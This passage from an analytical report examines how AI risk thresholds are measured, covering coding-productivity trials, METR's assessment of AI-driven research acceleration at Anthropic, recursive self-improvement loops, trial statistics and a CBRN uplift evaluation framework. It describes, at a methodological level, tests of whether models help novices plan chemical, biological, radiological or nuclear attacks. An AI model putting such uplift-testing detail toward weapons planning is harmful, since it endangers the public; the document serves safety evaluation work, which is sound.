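Even with a sound baseline, the result depends on what the researchers count. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks forecast to take the same time, but took 19% longer to finish. Under a threshold based on lines of code, this would have counted as a large gain, even though the tool slowed developers down. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies that found increases of 14% to 51% by counting lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes. Such figures can rise when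 people write longer code or break the same work into smaller pieces.

Extra code also makes work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still showing gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster. Because these data are observational, something other than AI may explain part of the change. They are still a reason to measure finished software as well as the code written, because a team can write much more code and release only a little more software.

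The gain in speed on a task can also differ from the gain in the value of the work. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The developer is ten times as fast, but may never have thought the chart worth ten hours. Some developers in METR's second trial said they had started choosing different kinds of tasks to suit the AI, which makes this problem more likely. METR (2026) therefore tried to separate speed from value in a survey in May, defining value as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the 349 technical workers reported a median change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR sees reasons to doubt the size of the effect, and the 2025 trial also gives reason for doubt.

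A real speed-up in coding still wouldn't translate directly into faster research, since researchers also have to choose experiments, interpret results and persuade colleagues. In a July note, METR (2026) gives a formula for the conversion:

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the gain in a researcher's total output. β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that researchers divide their time optimally both before and after.

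Take a researcher who used to spend half of the day coding and now codes three times as fast, so that β is 0.5 and g is 3:

| σ | What it means | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | More code can replace a little of the other work | 1.6 times |
| Close to 1 | The middle case, in which the share of time spent coding stays the same | 1.7 times |
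| 2 | Researchers can readily switch to projects that need more code | 2 times |

In the top row, eight hours of work used to include four hours of coding, which now take an hour and 20 minutes. The other four hours haven't changed, so the same work takes five hours and 20 minutes, and the researcher gets through 1.5 times as much. Even instant coding could at most double the output in that case, because the other half of the work would remain, but there is no such limit when σ is 2.

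The same threefold speed-up in coding would therefore meet a threshold of doubled research output only in the bottom row. METR doesn't know which case describes AI research, so it calculates the gain for a range of cases.

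## AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI: a threshold on a whole organisation

Whether faster coding leads to faster research is harder to measure when the operator is an entire company. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research and development (AI R&D). In its August 2026 risk report, the company judged itself by whether AI had made its research twice as fast. The operator here is the whole research staff, from the engineers who write training code to the managers who decide which experiments get computing power.

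METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains the concern that if AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, extreme and risky capabilities could appear suddenly, leaving less time to test each model before the next one arrives. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement compares a model with a very capable assistant for every researcher, so it describes help to individuals, whereas Anthropic's factor of two describes the progress of the whole laboratory.

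### From automation to pace

Anthropic's test changed during 2026. In its February risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Automation is a demanding test because a laboratory could double its pace well before a model could do the whole job, with people still doing whatever the model couldn't.

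METR made this objection in May, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It also thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested so and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

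In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post on ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low", but with less confidence, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Those tests can't show how much further later models improve.

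According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

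The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. A company that treats 2 as a sharp line can therefore report being below the threshold even though it can't tell from its evidence which side it is on.

In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These views are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high.

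### How METR measured a company's pace

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free for the work.

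The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, it is unclear from these data whether the pace has doubled.

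The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. METR could place them on the same timeline as released models by using the date when most Anthropic employees gained access.

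*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the internal models make it hard to maintain that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The released models alone would leave room for that argument. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

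Other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this may differ from 1.9 because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent doubling is a return to a normal rate.

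METR based its overall conclusion on more than the index. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. AECI uses tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on vaguer work, although it has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

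These measurements are likely to get harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company could double its pace for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as better managers or a lucky discovery. Two ratios are therefore easy to confuse:

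rise in pace = pace now / pace before October 2025

effect of AI = pace now / pace now without AI

METR could use dates and scores to estimate the rise in pace. Estimating AI's effect on that pace requires guessing how fast Anthropic would do the same work today without AI, which nobody can observe.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, so AI would be multiplying it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. On these figures, Anthropic would be close to a threshold of doubled pace but well short of one that requires AI to cause the doubling.

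Programmers were already using AI tools in early 2025, but this calculation treats that period as free of AI. It therefore leaves out any help they were already getting, and the true effect of AI could be larger than 1.6.

Most of the effect seems to come from people using AI as an assistant. Anthropic staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions matter less for now, though METR saw some signs that they will soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as writing that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The same models might accelerate another laboratory much less if its researchers were worse at choosing experiments or at spotting bad results.

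### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and one person's gain in productivity isn't the same as a speed-up of the whole company. METR has also found that survey respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. In its 2025 trial, developers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

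Even if the answers were accurate, they could be consistent with a doubling. Suppose that AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of k and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

As an illustration, take a project that needs 100 hours without AI, and suppose AI makes 55 of those hours go 12 times as fast. They shrink to 4.6 hours. The other 45 hours stay the same, so the project takes 49.6 hours:

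1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) ≈ 2.0

This is the fixed-proportions case of METR's formula for converting coding speed into research output. The 55% is not a measurement. It is simply a share that makes a twelvefold gain consistent with a doubling, and other shares give very different results:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Whole speed-up if that part goes 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
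|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 55% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 73% | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10 |

In the 55% row, doubling the speed-up from 6 times to 12 times raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.0. Staff could truthfully report that their gain had doubled while the company's pace barely changed. Raising the share makes much more difference. If the twelvefold figure is right, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to shares from about 25% to 73%.

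Diminishing returns are another possible explanation. Perhaps AI speeds up all the work twelvefold, but each extra experiment adds less than the last. If pace is proportional to research effort raised to the power of about 0.28, a twelvefold increase in effort doubles the pace.

Both explanations give a doubling today but different forecasts. Suppose the reported gain doubles again, to 24 times. If only 55% of the work is sped up, the pace would rise only to 2.1 times the original and could never exceed 2.2. With diminishing returns, it would rise to 2.4 times and keep growing. If people greatly exaggerated in the polls, neither explanation is needed. Polls alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether the company has crossed a threshold.

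### Work that Claude leads, and tasks that agents finish

Anthropic also uses an R&D Automation Index to estimate the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude takes the main role while a person supervises. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August.

The threshold concerns how fast the whole laboratory moves, which an index of who leads the work does not measure. If the 26% is a share of the research time that people would otherwise spend, the whole would speed up only by a factor of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, even if Claude's part took no time. A doubling would then have to come partly from work that people still lead with Claude's help, which fits what staff told METR.

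The index could also rise without any increase in pace. A manager might let Claude lead a project that a person would have finished just as quickly, perhaps to free that person for other work. Or the company might start many small projects that it would never have assigned to a person. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how they rate leadership could also affect the index.

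Still, the index may show AI moving into new parts of the research, which the polls can't measure. In the formula above, that would raise f, which matters more than k once k is large. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead most internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a weak basis for that forecast, because the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over.

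OpenAI's figures measure a different ability. In November 2026, the company reported that its agents, working without human help, had raised their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours from 23% to 46%. This doubled the success rate but cut the failure rate by less than a third, from 77% to 54%.

The value of that improvement depends on how long people spend checking the results. Suppose staff give an agent 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in total. Checking each result takes 20 minutes, and a person redoes every failure from scratch. At a success rate of 23%, the staff spend about 264 hours, so they work 1.14 times as fast. At 46%, they spend about 195 hours and work 1.5 times as fast. If checking took 80 minutes, the staff would lose time at 23% and save very little at 46%. The checking times are invented, but they show why an agent's success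 rate alone can't establish how much it speeds up a laboratory.

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that such agents are improving as fast as popular forecasts suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He reports that inside OpenAI this length grew far more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts and extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that real work is messier.

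Naam's finding and the doubling from 23% to 46% can both be correct. An agent that succeeds less than half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks is well short of 80%, so large gains at that length can leave the 80% measure almost unchanged. A high success rate matters most when nobody checks the work, so an agent that succeeds 46% of the time can already be useful to a researcher who checks its results. Naam's objection is therefore stronger against forecasts of full automation than against METR's estimate, which mostly reflects people working with AI assistance. He can also say less about Anthropic, which has published less detailed data.

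### Who controls the evidence

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check the reasoning behind the estimate that 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, or most of the analysis of what might slow progress.

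McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods that produced the speed-up. It is less convincing for hiding figures that show only the size of the speed-up, although such figures could sometimes reveal the methods.

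The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine them. A second team could reach a different figure from the same data. On the other hand, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Because they changed their minds after seeing the private data, their conclusion is somewhat more credible than if the data had confirmed what they expected.

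The evaluators also relied on the company's own measurements. Anthropic designed the version of the index that METR used, polled its own staff and supplied the scores for unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models. METR controlled the analysis independently, but a mistake in how Anthropic scored its internal models could have affected the estimate.

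Anthropic's incentives are mixed. Reaching the threshold could bring new duties and criticism, which gives the company a reason to report a low number. But it was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may welcome fast progress. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the October prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, and identifies "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core business plan. Mowshowitz says the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

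Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would elect a majority of the board under the planned share structure, can request an external review of the risk report. The Trust had not done so when TheZvi reviewed the August report. METR's assessment shows that a review with deep access is possible, but its terms gave Anthropic the final decision on what the public could read.

### Two statements in two days

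On 9 November, four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. The model's system card, which describes its tests and risks, says that Mythos 5.2 has not met the AI R&D threshold. On 10 November the company amended its prospectus to say that Anthropic itself has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects to have and its overall pace. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives both dates.

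These statements can both be true because the system card covers one model, while the prospectus covers a whole company, including its staff, software, computing power and many models, some of them unreleased. Several models can together double the pace of research even if none of them does so alone.

The statements also cover different periods. A system card describes a finished model, while the judgement in the prospectus also covers future models that Anthropic expects. Deciding early makes sense for this threshold because safeguards take time to prepare, and a laboratory has less time to prepare them when its research speeds up.

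A judgement based on overall pace doesn't have to separate AI's effect from other causes. On METR's figures, the overall pace has nearly doubled, while AI's own effect may be nearer a factor of 1.6. People who accept both figures could therefore answer "yes" if they consider the company's pace, or "no" if they consider only what a model contributes.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. According to METR, the July models may have crossed the early-warning line. If they did, the statement in the prospectus came nearly four months later. At twice the old pace of progress, that delay is equivalent to almost eight months.

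Different people are also responsible for acting on the two statements. A finding about Mythos 5.2 mainly concerns the people who test, secure and release that model, and they can restrict access to it, as Anthropic does by offering Mythos only to vetted organisations. Executives and board members are responsible for acting on a finding about the company, because they decide how staff use AI in research, how much computing power staff get and how quickly the next model follows. Keeping Mythos 5.2 from customers would do little to reduce that risk, because the acceleration comes from work inside the company.

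Regulators could fail to notice that an organisation has crossed a threshold if their rules cover only models. California's law and the European code both define thresholds by what a model can do. A company might therefore correctly report that no single model had reached the threshold, even though its research as a whole had doubled in speed. Someone who read only the Mythos 5.2 system card could easily, and wrongly, conclude that Anthropic was still below its threshold.

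### The loop, and a 14-day delay

A company that uses its models to build better ones is part of a positive, or self-reinforcing, feedback loop. A better model speeds up research, which produces the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research again.

Self-reinforcing feedback can level off. Suppose a new model adds 10 percentage points to the pace of research, and each later model adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20 points. If each model instead adds 1.2 times as much as the last, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and keep growing. Researchers can't tell which case applies from one measurement of the pace. They would need to measure how the gains change from one model to the next, and AECI's uncertainty makes that difficult.

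The gains could shrink if new ideas get harder to find, experiments have to wait for computing power, or some work remains too hard for AI. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck large enough to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the gains won't shrink.

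Anthropic has added a delay to the loop by barring staff from using new frontier models for research for 14 days. During that time, staff can continue their research with the models they already have. Suppose the next model needs 60 more days of work at the current pace, and the new model would make that work 1.5 times as fast. If staff could use the new model immediately, they would finish in 40 days. With the bar, they work at the old pace for 14 days and then do the remaining 46 days' worth of work in about 31 days, so they finish in about 45 days.

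The bar therefore delays the next model by less than five days. If the new model makes research k times as fast, and the work would otherwise take more than two weeks at the old pace, the delay is

14 × (1 − 1/k) days

The delay is just over two days for a model that makes research 1.2 times as fast, and seven days for one that doubles the pace. The rule slows the loop most when a model brings a large improvement, but even then by less than two weeks. The delay may be more valuable as time to test the model for dangerous behaviour before it starts shaping its successor.

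The effect also grows as models arrive faster. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training roughly a month or two apart, so a 14-day wait already takes up a noticeable part of each interval. If the next model needed only 14 more days of work at the old pace, researchers would finish it before they were allowed to use the current model, which would then contribute nothing to its immediate successor.

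## How to state the operator in a threshold

Anthropic's two statements about AI research were compatible only because one was about a model and the other was about a company. The other seven cases involve similar choices about what to measure, who operates the model and what to compare it with.

| Case | Object measured | Operator assumed | Baseline | Statistic | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
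| Aircraft handling | Pilot and aircraft in one task | Trained pilots | An agreed standard of performance | Rating from 1 to 10 | Differences between aircraft, when skilled pilots make up for them |
| Driving automation | Division of the driving between person and car | A driver who watches the road or is ready to take over | None | Level from 0 to 5 | Drivers' attention fading as the car improves |
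| Medical questions | Person with a chatbot | Members of the public | Their usual sources | Share naming a relevant condition | Correct suggestions that people left out |
| Puzzle games | Model with a harness | Nobody during the test | Number of actions a person needs | Squared ratio of actions | How much the memory settings added |
| Biology trial | Novice with AI in a laboratory | People with at most two weeks' experience | Internet without AI | Share finishing three core tasks | Bad plans that looked like poor laboratory skills |
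| Cyber attacks | Model alone, or a group using it | Nobody, or a skilled state group | None | Attempts completed, or share of the work | How much a few human decisions mattered |
| Software development | Developer with AI | Experts on their own code | Same developers without AI | Change in time | Tasks that developers withheld |
| AI research | A company's pace | The whole research staff | Its pace before October 2025 | Ratio of the two | How much of the rise AI caused |

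Aircraft testers settle these choices before the flight, but most AI thresholds name a capability and leave much of the rest to whoever runs the test. This vagueness now matters in law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator would struggle to show that a company had ignored a threshold if the company never said how it would decide whether a model had crossed it.

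### Six things to fix

A threshold is complete if two evaluators working separately would test the same kind of people in the same way and reach the same verdict from the same data. A complete threshold needs six elements. The example wording below is invented and describes a harmless laboratory task.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Operator | Adults who have passed one or two college biology courses and never worked in a laboratory |
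| Training and tools | Twenty hours of practice with AI models, the best harness the public can download, and a teaching laboratory |
| Time | 150 hours of work within eight weeks |
| Baseline | The same kind of people with a search engine and no AI |
| Statistic | Share of people who finish the whole task |
| Decision rule | Crossed, unless the trial rules out a rise of 5 percentage points or more |

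*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which sets out 33 guidelines, asks researchers to define their participants by knowledge of the subject and by skill with AI. These are different abilities. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, gave 667 people reasoning problems to solve with and without AI, and estimated each person's ability in both conditions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In a simplified form:

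chance of solving a problem alone = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

chance of solving it with AI = 1 / (1 + e^(b − κ))

b is the difficulty of the problem, θ is the person's ability alone and κ is their ability with AI. Suppose two people have a θ of 0 and face a problem with a b of 1. Alone, each has a 27% chance of solving it. With the same AI model, one has a κ of 1 and a 50% chance, while the other has a κ of 2 and a 73% chance. A recruiter who tested only their knowledge of the subject would think they were the same kind of operator.

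The real data support treating the two abilities as separate. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that a statistical model with separate abilities predicted people's answers better than one with a single ability, by about five standard errors. People who did well with AI on problems that it could solve alone also tended to do well on problems that it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80), so the strongest users weren't simply copying its answers. Few developers would think to screen novices for how well they work out what others know, but Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at this got more from the AI, even though the skill didn't help them when they worked alone.

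The same study shows how much the baseline matters. Compared with using no AI, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. Compared with using Llama, GPT-4o's uplift was only about 6 points. People in the study solved reasoning problems at a computer, so the figures may not carry over to laboratory work.

The amount of training participants receive affects whether a threshold describes people's use of a model now or in later years. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers often conflate how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release, once they had learned how. A release policy needs an estimate of that later performance, particularly if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, which can't be withdrawn. Giving participants twenty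 hours of practice instead of four is an inexpensive but partial way to approximate later users. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this kind of learning.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a useful rule for tools. Companies that sign it must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the likely misusers in the relevant scenario could, and must match the tools and harness that they expect people to use with the model. A company worried about a state's hackers must put more work into elicitation than one worried about lone amateurs, though the difference shrinks once an expert publishes a good harness that amateurs can use too. The rule covers how well evaluators run the model, but not whether an amateur could carry out the laboratory work.

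A time limit should cover calendar weeks as well as working hours, because agents can work unattended.

The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose 100 people each write a plan without AI and score 40 out of 100. A score of 80 means the plan would probably work. Model A raises everyone's score to 50. Model B raises ten people's scores to 90 and doesn't help the rest. Model A produces the higher average, 50 compared with 45, but only Model B helps anyone reach 80.

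| | Average score | Average of the best tenth | Share scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Model B | 45 | 90 | 10% |

Model A has the higher average, but only model B makes any operator dangerous. For misuse, the share of operators above a bar is usually the most relevant statistic, provided experts can agree where to set the bar. Reporting the results of the best tenth requires no bar, but in a group of 77 people that is only about eight, and some of them will have been lucky.

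### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose 5% of novices finish a task without a model, and a developer wants to know whether the model raises this to 10%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two success rates and p̄ their average, 7.5%. The number of people needed in each group is

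n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With these rates, the part in square brackets is 0.730 + 0.312, or 1.042. Its square is about 1.086, and dividing by 0.05² gives about 435 people in each group, or about 870 in total.

Active Site had 153 participants. By the same formula, groups of 76 are large enough to detect a quadrupling from 5% to 20%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether one kind of operator gains more than another takes about four times the sample, which would mean nearly 3,500 people here.

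The guidelines also recommend a stricter test for new claims about AI's effects, with p below 0.005 instead of 0.05. That would raise the number in each group to about 740. The stricter test suits a company's claim that its product makes workers faster, because false positives in a young field can mislead people for years. But it is a poor choice for a danger threshold if the developer acts only on a significant result, because a dangerous model is then more likely to pass.

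### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so a developer who treats "no significant difference" as a pass has an incentive to run small trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter.

A developer can judge whether a model crosses the threshold by using a 95% upper confidence bound on uplift, calculated with a method that would give a value above the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. The developer chooses the smallest uplift that would matter and treats the threshold as uncrossed only if the upper bound is below that uplift. A small trial has a high upper bound, so a developer who wants to clear a model has a reason to recruit more people.

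For Active Site's trial, the upper bound on AI's effect is about 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on how it's calculated, so the data rule out a rise of 10 points. They don't rule out a doubling, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates extends above 2. If the threshold were an absolute success rate with the model, only the group with AI would matter. Four of the 77 people in that group succeeded, so the upper bound on their success rate is about 11.5%, which rules out 15% but not 10%.

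This rule also requires large trials. Suppose again that 5% of people succeed without the model, and that a rise of 5 points would matter. If the model has no effect, a trial needs about 235 people in each group for the model to have an 80% chance of passing. If the model raises success to 7%, the trial needs about 775 in each group. Many harmless models would fail only because nobody could afford a trial that large.

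A threshold also needs a rule for results that neither confirm nor rule out a crossing. If the threshold is 2, one such result is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic chose caution in a similar case when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections. Requiring caution in the threshold itself would stop a company from choosing it only when convenient.

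### The exceedance framework, step by step

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* turns Amazon's threshold into a procedure with a yes-or-no result. Few other companies have published such a detailed procedure.

The procedure starts by defining the operator. It sets a maximum level of technical education for participants for each type of weapon, and a minimum for every type except nuclear. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, and 527 ended up in the study. They excluded people below the minimum because they couldn't act on a model's advice, and people above the maximum because they could supposedly plan or carry out an attack without it. The second reason is doubtful, because Aum Shinrikyo's trained members failed with biological weapons, and a model might have helped people like them a good deal.

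The next step is to specify the task. Every plan had to aim for at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, where the goal was to obtain and smuggle material. Experts scored each stage and the plan as a whole on measures such as accuracy and chance of success.

The researchers then looked for material uplift, which they defined as a statistically significant rise of at least 10% of a measure's range on at least one measure, both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. With so many measures, some would probably have appeared significant by chance, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons.

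Requiring both comparisons to show an effect reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing a real effect. If each comparison independently had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, both would detect it 64% of the time. For at least one type of weapon, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. A model that helped people write new plans but made existing ones worse could not meet this definition, even though an attacker could use it to write new plans.

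The 10% rule works better for some measures than others. On a scale from 0 to 10, it requires a rise of one point, so the 0.88 points that experts gained in OpenAI's 2024 trial would have fallen just short. For a success rate, it requires a rise of 10 percentage points, so a model that doubled novices' success from 5% to 10% would not count as giving material uplift, however large the trial.

Three further criteria apply to work done with the model. Two of them are that experts rate at least 10% of the work as equal to expert teaching, and that more than 70% of the plans involved technical instructions from the model. A program checks the second by looking for a word such as "steps" and a word such as "gram" in the same reply, so a harmless reply such as a recipe might qualify. The results for all four types of weapon easily met both criteria, which suggests that these criteria do little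 to separate dangerous models from others.

The last criterion is reliability. The researchers compared the experts' estimates of success with how often past plotters had gone on to use a weapon or, for nuclear material, had kept it from being recovered:

| Type | Rate in past cases | Experts' estimate with the model | Above the past rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | No |
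| Radiological | 7% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 17% | 8% | No |

A similar comparison applied to the chance of mass casualties in every scenario except the nuclear one. The model crossed the threshold for a type of weapon only if it met every criterion, which it did only for radiological weapons. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a further test the model no longer crossed the threshold.

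Historical rates give the threshold a basis outside the company. But the comparison is between experts' guesses about written plans and the outcomes of real plots, some by people with more skill than a novice. The bar is also highest where past attackers succeeded most often. The radiological bar is low because only 3 of 42 known plots led to the use of a weapon, and one or two more uses would have raised it considerably.

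Despite these problems, the framework is an advance because outsiders can see and dispute each choice. Its researchers expect to recalibrate the scoring and cut-offs as models improve.

### What to report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a one-sentence template for stating a trial's result. For Active Site's main result, it would read roughly: among novices attempting three core laboratory tasks, access to mid-2025 AI models changed the completion rate by an estimated −1.4 percentage points over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone, and applying this to other people, tasks or models requires more evidence. The template also includes a confidence interval. It covers the operator, baseline, time and statistic, but leaves out training and the decision rule. Nobody has yet tested whether following the paper's 33 guidelines improves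 studies.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of the model itself, developed with 23 experts for benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. A company following it should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods. If the company compares the model with people, it should say whom it recruited and how it got them to perform well. It should also say which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether it decided this before the test.

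McCaslin and colleagues point out that the standard measures the quality of the report, not of the test, so a company could clearly describe a poor test. When details are too dangerous to publish, they recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including that body's statement in the report. This would also help with commercial secrets like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic, although readers would still have to take the evidence on trust.

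### Should a threshold rest on the model or the pair?

A good reason to set the threshold on the model alone is that a developer controls the model's training and release, but not who will use it or how skilled they will become. Evaluators can also rerun a benchmark on each new version, whereas a trial needs new participants every time. Active Site's trial ran for eight weeks, and Anthropic's recent internal models finished training a month or two apart, so a trial's results could easily arrive after the next model is trained.

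Trials with people also have limits that more money won't fully remove. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't recruit real attackers and have to use students or professionals, whose motives differ. A trial usually covers one route to a harmful result, and finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others. The model may also change during the study. One practitioner saw a model refuse many more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available.

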